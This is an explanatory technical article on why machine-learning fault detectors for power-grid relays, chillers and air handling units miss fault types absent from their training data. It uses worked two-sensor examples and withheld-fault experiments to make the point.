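# Why machine-learning fault detectors miss faults absent from their training data

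## What a fault detector is and what its training data can lack

A fault detector is a program that reads measurements from a piece of equipment and reports whether the equipment is healthy or faulty. In older detectors, an engineer writes the rule, such as a current above which a breaker must open. A machine-learning detector learns its rule from examples, which are recordings or simulations of the equipment in known states. It can be very accurate on faults that resemble its examples, but it may report a kind of fault missing from them as normal operation.

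Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, measured one such failure on a chiller, a machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning. They trained a neural network on healthy readings and on readings of six types of deliberately created fault at their most severe, leaving out a seventh type, too much oil in the chiller. The network raised an alarm on every new reading of the six severe faults, but on only 13.3% of the readings taken with too much oil. A modified network that also learned to reconstruct healthy readings flagged 99.9% of the excess-oil readings, so they did differ from healthy ones.

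An earlier study of the same chiller, *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2019), left out the oil data because a previous analysis had found limitations in them. The exact percentage therefore deserves less weight than the contrast with the faults in the network's training data.

### From sensor readings to an alarm

A detector usually takes as input a window of sensor readings from a short stretch of time. On power lines, this stretch is very short. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated 110 kV grid in which each measuring point records three currents and three voltages 9,600 times a second. Each window covers 50 milliseconds, so it holds 480 samples of six quantities, or 2,880 numbers,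 and a new window starts every 5 milliseconds. A chiller changes far more slowly, and the chiller experiments recorded data every ten seconds. Jin and colleagues gave their network sixteen quantities at a time, including water temperatures, flow rates, refrigerant pressures and the compressor's power draw.

The detector gives each window x a score s(x). A higher score means that a fault is more likely, and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of choosing τ. A developer can fix it at a round value such as 0.5, or adjust it until false alarms on the available data stay under a chosen limit, such as 1% of healthy cases. Either way, the detector treats any window that scores at or below τ as normal. A plain detector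 has no output that means "unlike anything in the training data". It scores a window from an unfamiliar fault like any other, and whether it raises an alarm depends on where training placed the boundary between healthy and faulty examples.

Detectors differ in the examples they need. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both healthy and faulty operation, and it can often identify the type of fault as well as detect it. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 studies in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* and found that supervised learning dominates research on power grids. A healthy-data detector learns only from healthy operation and flags departures from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress healthy readings and then reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar readings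 less accurately, so the detector uses the size of the error to score how abnormal a reading is.

A healthy-data detector needs no fault examples, but it cannot tell one fault from another. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (2026) points out that some grid faults produce measurements inside the normal operating range, and that this kind of detector misses them however large the model is.

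### Relays, chillers and air handling units

A fault on a power grid is an abnormal condition, such as failed insulation or an unintended conducting path between two lines or from a line to the ground. It typically causes high currents that heat and strain the equipment. A protective relay measures current and voltage at its location and, when it detects a fault, opens a circuit breaker to cut off the faulty section. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) note in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* that the relay has milliseconds to decide. According to the relay manufacturer SEL (2007), the purpose of relays is to maintain service while limiting harm to property and personnel.

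If a relay misses a fault, current keeps flowing into the fault until another device acts. This can destroy equipment or kill people, since a live wire on the ground endangers anyone who comes near. Such a wire may also be hard to detect. On dry ground, it causes a high-impedance fault (a fault through a poor conductor), which draws little current.

Failures to trip are a small but serious share of relay errors. WECC, which monitors grid reliability in western North America, counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations of protection systems in the last quarter of 2025 (*Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard*, 2026). Six were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC rates these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer and remote protection has to clear it. The leading causes of misoperations that quarter were wrong settings,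 relay failures and staff errors, so the count shows why missed faults matter but doesn't measure how well machine-learning detectors perform.

The stakes in buildings are mostly lower. A chiller's sensors monitor the water and refrigerant moving through the machine, and its typical faults are leaks, blocked tubes and weak water flow. An air handling unit (AHU) conditions air and distributes it through a building using fans, coils and dampers, which are movable flaps that regulate air flow. Its sensors measure quantities such as air temperature, air flow and pressure. One typical fault is a damper stuck at 20% open. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) describes how the unit can then no longer mix outdoor and recirculated air properly, which increases energy use and worsens air quality.

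Such a fault may go unnoticed for months because the control system compensates by working harder. It usually wastes energy, makes the building less comfortable and adds wear to the equipment. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 15% to 30% of the energy in commercial buildings is wasted by heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment that is faulty, poorly maintained, degraded or badly controlled. Undetected faults account for only part of that waste. A fault can do more harm in an operating theatre, which relies on ventilation to keep infection down, or in a data centre, where servers soon overheat without cooling.

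### Two ways to be wrong

A detector can miss a fault or raise an alarm over healthy equipment. The chiller experiment with the withheld oil fault shows both errors. Each row of the table applies the rates that Jin, Tan and colleagues published for their ordinary network to 1,000 readings.

| State of the chiller | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 64 | 936 |
| Six severe faults, present in training | 1,000 | 0 |
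| Too much oil, absent from training | 133 | 867 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty cases that the detector reports as normal. It is 867 / 1,000, or 86.7%, for the oil fault and zero for the six severe faults. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the detector reports as faulty, here 64 / 1,000, or 6.4%. Both rates are needed, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. The miss rate also depends on which faulty cases are counted. Pooling the two faulty rows gives 43%, which is far from the rate for either row.

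Power engineers call the two aims *dependability*, which means no missed faults, and *security*, which means no unnecessary operations. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995), defines security as the probability of no unwanted operation under given conditions over a given time. It uses *reliability* only for the two aims together.

For a given model, reducing false trips generally means missing more faults. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, using 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line. They set each detector's threshold to keep false trips under a fixed limit and then counted the misses. With a limit of one false trip per 1,000 healthy windows, a model made of many small decision trees missed 0.007% of the windows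 from established faults. With a limit of one per 100,000, it missed 1.6%. For a simple linear model, the miss rate rose from 2.0% to 45.9%. The training and test data contained the same types of fault, so the trade-off exists even when the training data have no gap. An operator who cannot tolerate needless trips will raise the threshold and accept more misses on both familiar and unfamiliar faults.

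### Four gaps in the training data

Fault data fall into subgroups, or strata, by the fault's type, severity and location and by the equipment's operating condition. An *unseen fault* is one from a stratum with no examples in the training data. Statisticians call such data *out-of-distribution*, a term that also covers healthy operation under unfamiliar conditions. Four gaps in training data recur in the experiments on grids and buildings.

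The training data may lack a whole fault type, meaning a kind of defect with its own physical cause, such as the excess oil in the chiller. Chen and colleagues have compiled a library of 469 fault types for the chillers, boilers, air handling units and related equipment of one common kind of building system. The chiller experiments, which researchers have reused for two decades, covered eight fault types.

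Training data can include a type of fault but lack some of its severities. In the chiller data, reduced condenser water flow ranges from a 10% cut at its mildest to a 40% cut at its most severe (*A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data*, 2020). A detector trained only on the most severe examples has to extrapolate to the milder ones. The network that caught every severe fault in the table above caught only 50.3% of readings when faults were at their mildest level.

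The training data may lack an operating condition, such as a load, season, control mode or grid layout. For example, an air handling unit in heating mode in winter keeps its outdoor-air damper at the minimum position. In milder weather, the controls open the damper, sometimes fully, to cool the building with outside air. A damper stuck near its minimum therefore looks faulty only in milder weather. If all the healthy examples come from winter, a detector could easily pass the stuck damper as normal in spring.

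Finally, the training data may come from another location or another machine. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues trained detectors on the measurements of one relay at a time and applied each to the seven other relays on the same simulated grid. Each detector had to detect faults anywhere in the grid from a single point, which is hard, and the average miss rate was 39.9% even at the relay that supplied the training data. At the other relays, the miss rate fell to 31.8%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 34.1%. The gap in the training data therefore mostly produced false alarms rather than missed faults, although the miss rate reached 57.3% in the worst pairing of relays. Moving to a different grid changes more than the relay's position, and Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvEMTBench* that strong results on one network do not establish how a model will behave on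 another.

### Why the gaps are normal

Equipment works normally most of the time, so sensors record few faults. Staff often repair those faults before the sensors have recorded them at several severities or through a change of season. Some faults are also mislabeled. In the heating substation data used in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025), customers may not have reported faults that left their rooms warm, and any unreported faults would be labeled as normal operation.

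Experimenters can produce the missing examples by causing faults deliberately, though it takes effort. For the chiller data, they plugged condenser tubes and added nitrogen to the refrigerant. For a well-known set of AHU data, they ran two units side by side in real weather, introduced faults by hand into one and kept the other healthy for comparison. Even so, the AHU set has eleven faults in spring, eight in summer and six in winter, and some occur in only one season. Jin, Li and colleagues consider it technically infeasible to collect every fault type at every severity for systems this complex.

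Deliberate short circuits on a transmission grid put equipment and people at risk, so researchers mostly simulate them. Only 16.0% of the 119 studies in the 2025 scoping review used real-world data. Simulation can produce faults in large numbers. In the data for the eight-relay experiment, 68% of all windows contain a fault, a far higher proportion than on any working grid. But simulated faults cover only the range that the modeller chose. The 9,022 simulated faults on the 90 kV line all have a resistance between 0 and 10 ohms. A broken wire on dry ground can have a resistance many times higher, and a detector trained on those simulations has no example of such a fault.

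## How training leaves an unseen fault on the normal side

A developer trains a supervised detector by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. A fault with no examples does not affect these adjustments.

### What training minimises

Suppose the training data hold n examples. Example i has readings xᵢ and a label yᵢ, healthy or faulty. The detector turns the readings into an output f(xᵢ), here its estimated probability of a fault, and a loss function ℓ measures how badly that output fits the label. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a faulty example costs −ln f(x). That is 0.01 if the detector puts the probability of a fault at 99%, and 4.6 if it puts it at 1%. Ordinary training searches for the detector with the lowest average loss:

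R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, start from this formula to explain why classifiers with good average results can fail on particular subgroups. Grouping the examples by stratum makes the reason visible. If stratum c supplies n_c of the n examples, and R_c(f) is the average loss on those, then

R(f) = Σ_c (n_c / n) · R_c(f)

A fault with no training examples has n_c = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Two detectors that agree on every training example therefore have the same average loss, even if one raises an alarm on every reading from the missing fault and the other on none. Minimising the loss cannot favour the detector that catches the fault. The choice between them depends on the type of model, its starting values and any penalty on complexity, none of which carries information about the missing fault.

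Rare strata have the same problem as absent ones, but less severely. Sohoni and colleagues give an example with linear classifiers in which, as one stratum's share of the data shrinks towards zero, ordinary training's accuracy on that stratum also falls towards zero, at least in proportion to its share. If training instead minimises the loss on the worst-performing stratum, accuracy stays close to 100%. But this works only for strata that have some examples in the data, because training cannot measure the loss on a stratum with none.

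### A detector with two sensors

A machine with two sensors, whose readings are x₁ and x₂, illustrates where training puts the boundary. In healthy operation, the readings are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The one known fault raises the mean of x₁ to 4 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The training data contain equal numbers of healthy and faulty readings, and missed faults and false alarms count equally.

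The best possible detector compares how likely a reading is in each of the two states. For these distributions, the probability of a fault works out as

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 4x₁))

The predicted fault probability passes 50% at x₁ = 2, so the detector raises an alarm when x₁ is above 2. It misses about 2.3% of readings from the known fault and raises false alarms on about 2.3% of healthy readings. The second sensor does not appear in the formula because its readings have the same distribution in the healthy and known-fault examples.

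Now suppose three other faults can occur, none of them in the training data. Each changes the mean readings but not the spread.

| State | Mean (x₁, x₂) | Fault probability at the mean | Readings without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (0, 0) | 0.03% | 97.7% |
| Known fault | (4, 0) | 99.97% | 2.3% |
| Unseen fault | (3, 3) | 98.2% | 15.9% |
| Unseen fault | (0, 4) | 0.03% | 97.7% |
| Unseen fault | (−4, 0) | less than 0.00000001% | over 99.9999% |

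All three unseen faults lie at least as far from the healthy mean as the known fault does. Only about one healthy reading in 3,000 falls that far out, so a detector that measured distance from the healthy data would flag most readings from any of them. The trained detector instead measures how far a reading has moved in the direction of the known fault. It passes readings from the fault at (0, 4) as often as it passes healthy ones. The fault at (−4, 0) moves x₁ in the opposite direction from the known fault, and its average reading gets a lower fault probability than a perfectly healthy one.

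Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, call this the "false negative modeling" problem. The best classifier depends on the ratio of the density of normal data to the density of known anomalies. Far from both groups, each density is close to zero, but their ratio can still be enormous. A reading at (−4, 0) is about 26 billion times as likely under healthy operation as under the known fault, though very unlikely under either. In their medical example, if all the sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, the classifier labels a patient with abnormally low pressure as normal. They propose scattering artificial anomalies across the whole range of possible readings, so that the anomaly density never falls to zero.

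The example also shows how absence differs from rarity. Suppose the fault at (0, 4) supplied a fraction α of the faulty training examples, and the developer had unlimited data and a model that could fit any boundary. The ideal boundary would then also run above the healthy readings, at about x₂ = 2 + ¼ ln(1/α). If one faulty example in a hundred came from this fault, that part of the boundary would be near 3.15 and the miss rate would be about 19%. At one in a million, it would be near 5.45 and the miss rate would be about 91%. As α approaches zero, the upper boundary moves up without limit, leaving only the original line at x₁ = 2.

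### Resemblance to a known fault

The detector catches 84% of readings from the new fault at (3, 3) because this fault raises x₁, as the known fault does. Its unusual value of x₂ has no effect. A detector catches an unseen fault when that fault resembles a known one in the features the model uses, even if it differs in other features or in its physical cause. Tan and colleagues found low miss rates on many of the strata they withheld from training, and they offer the same explanation, that the withheld faults may have resembled faults that remained in the data.

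Experiments outside engineering show that training on one type of anomaly can help a detector catch similar types but make it miss more of the dissimilar ones. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared a detector trained only on normal data with a version that also learned from one labelled type of anomaly. On a dataset that records misuse of the cellular radio spectrum, the first detector caught almost none of two closely related types of misuse. After training on one of them, the second caught more than 93% of both, but the detection rate on two dissimilar types fell by more than 50%.

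The loss occurred when the labelled anomalies were close to the normal data, which forced large changes to the scores in that region. When Ye and colleagues trained on anomalies very different from the normal data, detection of the other types fell little. With images of tops as the normal class and sneakers as the labelled anomaly, detection of sandals, boots and bags rose to 80% or more. Adding a fault type to the training data can therefore improve detection of similar faults while worsening detection of unrelated ones, though it does not always do so.

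### Sensors that drop out

Engineers rarely give a detector every available measurement. They select features that separate the known states, partly to save computation and partly because irrelevant inputs make a model harder to fit. In the two-sensor machine, any such procedure would discard x₂, which looks the same in healthy operation and under the known fault. Discarding it would not make the detector worse at recognizing the faults in the data.

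The fault at (0, 4) cannot be distinguished from healthy operation using the remaining sensor, x₁, because its readings have exactly the same distribution in both cases. At any threshold, the alarm rate on the fault therefore equals the false-alarm rate. A more powerful model or an added uncertainty estimate cannot improve on that if it works only from x₁. For the fault at (−4, 0), x₁ still contains evidence that a better detector could use.

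A neural network can lose information in a similar way even when no sensor is removed. Its last layer usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of internal features, and training makes many of the weights small. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that these small weights help distinguish known classes but also suppress features that would reveal an unknown input. To illustrate this, they compare images of one known class with unfamiliar images that a network had confidently placed in that class. The two groups were hard to separate by class score, which averaged 8.96 for the familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones. A measure that also used the features before weighting averaged 0.65 for the familiar images and 0.37 for the unfamiliar ones.

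That evidence comes from networks trained on photographs, and a detector with sixteen sensor inputs may behave differently. Still, the chiller network that missed the excess oil fits the same explanation, because the measurements contained signs of the fault that ordinary training had not taught it to use.

Sometimes the network never learns the feature that would reveal a new fault. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that standard methods for spotting unknown classes detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An input with all the familiar features of a known class plus new ones would then pass as known. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) links this to consistent false negatives when an anomaly appears only in features that the network encodes poorly. A detector could therefore miss a fault that disturbs one poorly encoded measurement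 but leaves the usual signals intact.

### A forced choice among known states

Many detectors output a probability for each state in the training data, and these probabilities add up to one. A neural network usually obtains them with the softmax function, which turns raw class scores f₁, …, f_K into

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The denominator includes only the K known states, so the result is a probability that assumes one of them is the true state. No probability is left for any other state.

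At (0, 4), the healthy density is about 1/3,000 of its peak, and the known fault's density is about 1/9,000,000 of its peak. Such low values suggest that the reading comes from neither state. Dividing the healthy density by the sum of the two hides how low both are and gives a 99.97% probability of healthy operation.

Refusing to decide when the top probability is low would still miss most readings from the fault at (0, 4). If the two-sensor detector required a probability of at least 90%, it would refuse to decide only when x₁ lies between about 1.45 and 2.55. About 93% of the fault's readings fall below that band, so the detector would still pass them as healthy with high confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on the softmax probability somewhat improves the handling of unknown images but does not solve the problem. Boult et al. explain in *Learning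 and the Unknown* that, in general, an unknown input need not produce an uncertain output from a learning system.

A detector forced to choose between healthy and several known faults may mislabel an unseen fault as one of the known faults rather than as healthy. The operator then gets an alarm with a misleading diagnosis, which is usually better than no alarm.

### Readings far from the data

Every trained model must give some output for readings outside the range of its examples. A decision tree does so by applying a series of cut-offs to individual sensors, so its outermost regions extend without limit. A tree that split the two-sensor data once, at x₁ = 2, would give the same answer at x₁ = −4 or −400 as for ordinary healthy readings.

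A neural network can become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a very common design, in which each internal unit replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and each class score is a linear function of the input within a region. For almost any input x, the scaled input tx eventually stays in one region as the number t grows. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to t, and the softmax function pushes the probability of the leading class towards 100%.

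The theorem does not determine which class the detector will favour. In some directions it will favour a fault class and raise an alarm, but in others it will favour the healthy class. Likewise, in the two-sensor formula, the odds in favour of healthy operation rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for every unit that x₁ moves to the left.

Hein and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. An option to reject uncertain inputs does not help either, because the network is confident there. They contrast such networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored points. Far from those points, the scores shrink toward zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal.

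The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Image pixels and real sensor readings have a limited range, so the proof does not guarantee a confident error on any particular machine. But it does show that a network of this kind will not automatically become less confident as readings get stranger.

### A threshold set on known faults

Developers choose a detector's threshold last. When they set it by a false-alarm limit, they usually then report the share of labelled anomalies that score above it, as Ye and colleagues describe. The unseen fault affects neither the threshold nor the reported share.

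The table applies different false-alarm limits to the two-sensor machine.

| False-alarm rate | Alarm when x₁ exceeds | Misses, known fault | Misses, fault at (3, 3) | Misses, fault at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.3% | 4.3% | 90.0% |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.7% | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 18.1% | 53.6% | 99.9% |

A developer who accepts missing just under 5% of readings from the known fault could choose the third row. The detector would then also miss a quarter of the readings from the fault at (3, 3), and the developer could not see this from the validation data.

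When a detector separates the known states very well, a wide range of thresholds gives almost the same results on the available data. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing a lower threshold within that range, which makes the detector more sensitive to unseen faults with little loss of performance on familiar data. That would help detect the fault at (3, 3), which already scores higher than most healthy readings. It would do almost nothing for the fault at (0, 4), because a threshold low enough to catch half of that fault's readings would also cause false alarms on half of all healthy readings.

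### Early statements of the problem

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran into this problem in the early 1990s while building a monitor for the large dish antennas that track spacecraft. Smyth and Mellstrom, in *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems*, collected data by switching faulty components in and out of an antenna's control loop in the Mojave Desert. They trained a small neural network on normal operation and three faults, using twelve features from each four-second window of readings. In a field test in November 1991, the network misclassified 0.84% of 596 windows. All the errors were false alarms, so it missed no faults in that test.

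They then trained a network on only three of the four states and gave it data from the fourth. Its strongest output was for the normal state, and was even stronger than on the normal training data. They wrote that in practice the new class would be "completely masked". The fault at (−4, 0) in the two-sensor example produces the same pattern. A second model estimated how densely the training data filled each part of the feature space. It gave the new data a much lower likelihood than its training data, so it could have flagged the new data.

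Smyth and Mellstrom traced the failure to models that learn only the differences between classes. They noted that for an input far from the examples, the answer may depend on arbitrary details such as the starting values of the training algorithm. Their paper *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992) presented the general problem to machine-learning researchers as that of designing a classifier that can reject classes it was not trained on. In *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems* (1993), they pointed out that earlier monitors, including their own, assumed that the list of possible states was complete and that labelled data existed for every state on it. They considered both assumptions unrealistic for most real systems.

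In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth explained that a complete list of faults was unattainable because an antenna has thousands of possible faults. Each is very unlikely, but there is a significant chance that at least one will occur over time. He added an "unknown" state to the monitor and used a density model to estimate its probability. The network then divided only the remaining probability among the known states. During a trial, this version labelled a brief disturbance as unknown, and the original sensor data confirmed an unusual event. Without the density model, the monitor also detected the disturbance but assigned it to a known fault.

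In further tests, Smyth left various known faults out of the network's training, and the extended monitor detected all of them as unknown. But the method required guessing how readings would look under faults that nobody had recorded. Its density model also used only two of the twelve features, because density estimates become unreliable with many inputs. The monitor could therefore have missed a fault visible only in the other ten, just as a detector without x₂ misses the fault at (0, 4).

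*Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) also argues that methods derived from supervised learning are likely to miss new classes of anomaly, because they learn to tell classes apart instead of describing the data.

Researchers in image recognition gave the idea a formal definition. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), used the term *open space* for the parts of the input space far from any known data, where there is no good basis for assigning a label. A linear classifier assigns one anyway, because it splits the whole space in two. They defined open-space risk as the share of a class's territory that lies in open space:

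R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that also contains the training examples of the class. For a fault detector, the region that matters is the one labelled healthy. In the two-sensor machine, 98.9% of healthy readings lie within 3 units of the healthy mean, and everything farther away can be treated as open space. Open space then makes up 87% of the area labelled healthy within a circle of radius 10 around the mean, and 99.8% within a radius of 100.

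Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising open-space risk together with the ordinary training error, which would penalise a classifier for labelling regions far from any training data. Their first method added a second boundary parallel to the original one, which reduced the half-space to a slab. In the two-sensor machine, a second line at x₁ = −2 would catch about 98% of readings from the fault at (−4, 0) but would double the false-alarm rate to 4.6%. The slab would still extend without limit along x₂, so the detector would miss about 95% of readings from the fault at (0, 4).

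## Experiments that withhold one fault type at a time

Engineers can measure how a detector handles an unseen fault without waiting for a new one. They choose one fault type in the data, keep every example of it out of training, and then test the detector on those examples.

Tan and colleagues ran 44 experiments with data from a chiller, air handling units and a simulated power grid, each time withholding a different stratum from the training data. Their detectors had miss rates close to zero on 36 of the withheld strata. On the other eight, detectors built in the usual way performed poorly. So a fault's absence from the training data does not determine whether a detector will miss it.

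### The three datasets

The chiller data come from RP-1043, a research project of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. The chiller has a cooling capacity of 90 tons, or 316 kW. Its refrigerant absorbs heat from the building's water in the evaporator and releases it to a second water circuit in the condenser. The experimenters ran the chiller under 27 operating conditions, which *A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data* describes as combinations of cooling load, condenser water temperature and chilled water temperature.

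Tan and colleagues used six of the chiller's faults: low water flow in the condenser, low water flow in the evaporator, a refrigerant leak, too much refrigerant, a fouled condenser and non-condensable gas in the refrigerant. Each fault occurs at four severities, and when they withheld a fault, they withheld all four severities of it.

The air-handling data come from another ASHRAE project, RP-1312, which compared a faulty unit with an identical healthy one. Because the controls work differently in each season, Tan and colleagues treated spring, summer and winter as separate datasets. The 25 seasonal faults cover 16 types, some of which, such as a stuck exhaust damper, appear in all three seasons. A spring detector was trained only on spring data, so it had no examples of a fault withheld in spring, even if the summer data contained some.

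Cui, El-Arroudi and Weng (2018) generated the grid data for *A Feature Selection Method for High Impedance Fault Detection* by simulating a 25 kV feeder, a line that distributes power to local customers. Da Silva, Lopes and Vieira Junior point out in *A Feature Selection and Generalization Analysis for High Impedance Fault Classification* that high-impedance faults on such lines endanger people nearby and can start fires.

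Each simulated fault has one of six impedances, from 50 to 550 ohms in steps of 100, and occurs at one of three locations. The four fault types are short circuits from one wire to ground, between two wires, from two wires to ground, and across all three phases. The simulation also varies the load from 30% to 100% and uses three arrangements of local generators. It includes non-fault events, such as switching loads and capacitors on and off. These also disturb the currents, so a detector cannot simply raise an alarm at every sudden change.

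| Dataset | Strata withheld in turn | Hard strata |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller, by fault type | 6 | 2 |
| Air handling units, spring faults | 11 | 1 |
| Air handling units, summer faults | 8 | 1 |
| Air handling units, winter faults | 6 | 1 |
| Grid, by fault type | 4 | 1 |
| Grid, by location | 3 | 1 |
| Grid, by impedance | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 8 |

Nine of these strata are grid locations or impedances rather than fault types, so the study withheld 35 actual fault types, six of which were hard.

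### Models and thresholds

Tan and colleagues tested decision trees and neural networks, each alone and in ensembles of five and ten. They trained each member of an ensemble on a random sample of the available data, a method called *bagging*, so that the members would differ. The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores.

For each withheld stratum, they split the remaining data into a development set for building the detector and a test set of familiar faults. They then counted misses on the withheld stratum at six thresholds. One threshold was a fixed score of 0.5, and the other five allowed false alarms on 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the healthy cases in the development set. As expected, miss rates on the withheld strata fell as the permitted false-alarm rate rose.

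### The eight hard strata

Tan and colleagues published their miss rates only as plots. Jin's 2020 dissertation, *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning*, covers the chiller and air-handling experiments again but also presents the results only in figures. Exact percentages are therefore unavailable, but the plots show roughly how large the miss rates are.

One set of plots shows how many withheld readings each detector missed. The table lists the highest number marked on each plot's vertical axis, which should be close to the largest count in the plot because the axes appear to be fitted to the data. These numbers cannot be converted into miss rates because the study does not list the number of readings in each stratum.

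| Withheld stratum | Related faults left in the data | Top of axis, trees | Top of axis, networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant leak | Too much refrigerant | 2,500 | 1,750 |
| Condenser fouling | Low condenser water flow | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Blocked air filter, spring | No other filter fault | 1,000 | 250 |
| Cooling valve working in reverse, summer | Same valve stuck or unstable | 700 | 500 |
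| Cooling valve stuck, winter | No other cooling-valve fault | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fourth grid fault type | The three other types | 500 | 4,000 |
| One grid location | Two other locations | 250 | 300 |
| Second grid impedance | Five other impedances | 1,500 | 200 |

Neither networks nor trees were better in every case. The axis for the fourth grid fault type goes eight times as high for networks as for trees, while the axis for the second impedance goes more than seven times as high for trees as for networks. Both kinds of model learned from the same known faults, so the difference in how they treat a missing fault comes from their design.

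The study labels two of the hard strata inconsistently. For winter, the label is a stuck cooling valve in the text and the plots of missed readings, but a stuck outdoor-air damper in the plots that compare training methods. For the grid, the label is location 2 in some plots and location 4 in others, although the data contain only three locations.

Both faults also occur in the spring data, and neither was hard to detect there when withheld. So whichever winter label is correct, the same type of fault was easy to detect in spring and hard to detect in winter.

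### Why some faults resemble known ones

Tan and colleagues suggest that resemblance may explain the low miss rates, but they do not examine the individual faults. The physics of the equipment plausibly explains several of the results.

Too much refrigerant raises the pressure in a chiller's condenser. Non-condensable gas also raises it, as does low condenser water flow, which leaves the refrigerant hotter. A detector trained on the gas and water-flow faults will probably learn to treat high pressure as a sign of a fault, so it should catch an overcharge even if its training data contained none. A refrigerant leak tends to lower the pressure instead, so the detector may classify it as healthy, as happened with the fault at (−4, 0) in the two-sensor example.

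*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a supervised detector that missed a downward drift in one measurement because its training data contained no downward failures.

Condenser fouling is harder to explain. Plugged tubes leave less surface for removing heat, which raises the refrigerant's temperature and pressure, much as low water flow does. But low water flow also lowers the flow meter reading, from 270 gallons a minute to 162 at its most severe. A detector can learn to recognize low flow from the meter alone and give little weight to small rises in pressure. Such a detector has not learned the sign that would reveal fouling, which raises the pressure but leaves the water flow unchanged.

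For the air handling units, Tan and colleagues used sensor measurements selected in a 2017 study by Li, Zhou, Hu and Spanos, which ranked them by how much information each gives about each fault. In spring, the most informative measurement for a stuck outdoor-air damper was the air flow into the rooms, while for a stuck exhaust damper it was the return air flow. Neither measures the damper's position. Two faults in similar parts can therefore show up in different sensors, so a detector trained on one fault may not learn to use the sensor that reveals the other.

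The summer result fits this pattern. A reversed cooling valve closes when the controller calls for more cooling. The training data still contained two other faults of the same valve, but their symptoms differ. A stuck valve stops responding and an unstable one swings back and forth, whereas a reversed valve moves steadily in the wrong direction.

An outdoor-air damper stuck near its minimum position looks almost normal in winter. So does a cooling valve stuck closed, because heating mode keeps that valve closed. Such faults resemble healthy operation more than any other fault. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* handles grid faults of this kind by training a separate detector for each one, which requires examples of that fault.

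The fourth type of grid fault in the study's list is the three-phase fault. The other three types affect the phases unequally, so a detector trained on them can rely on the imbalance between the currents. A three-phase fault raises all three currents together, as switching on a large load does. A fault with 150 ohms in each phase would draw about 4 MW from this feeder, well within the 15 MVA rating of its main transformer. The healthy examples include load switching, so a detector may well have learned to treat a balanced rise in current as normal.

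The impedance result is more surprising. If the numbering follows the order of the values, the hard stratum is 150 ohms, which lies between two values that remained in the training data. Faults with the highest impedance draw the least current, so they would seem the hardest to detect. In tests on a simulated 90 kV line, Oelhaf and colleagues found that higher fault resistance was the operating factor most consistently linked to missed trips.

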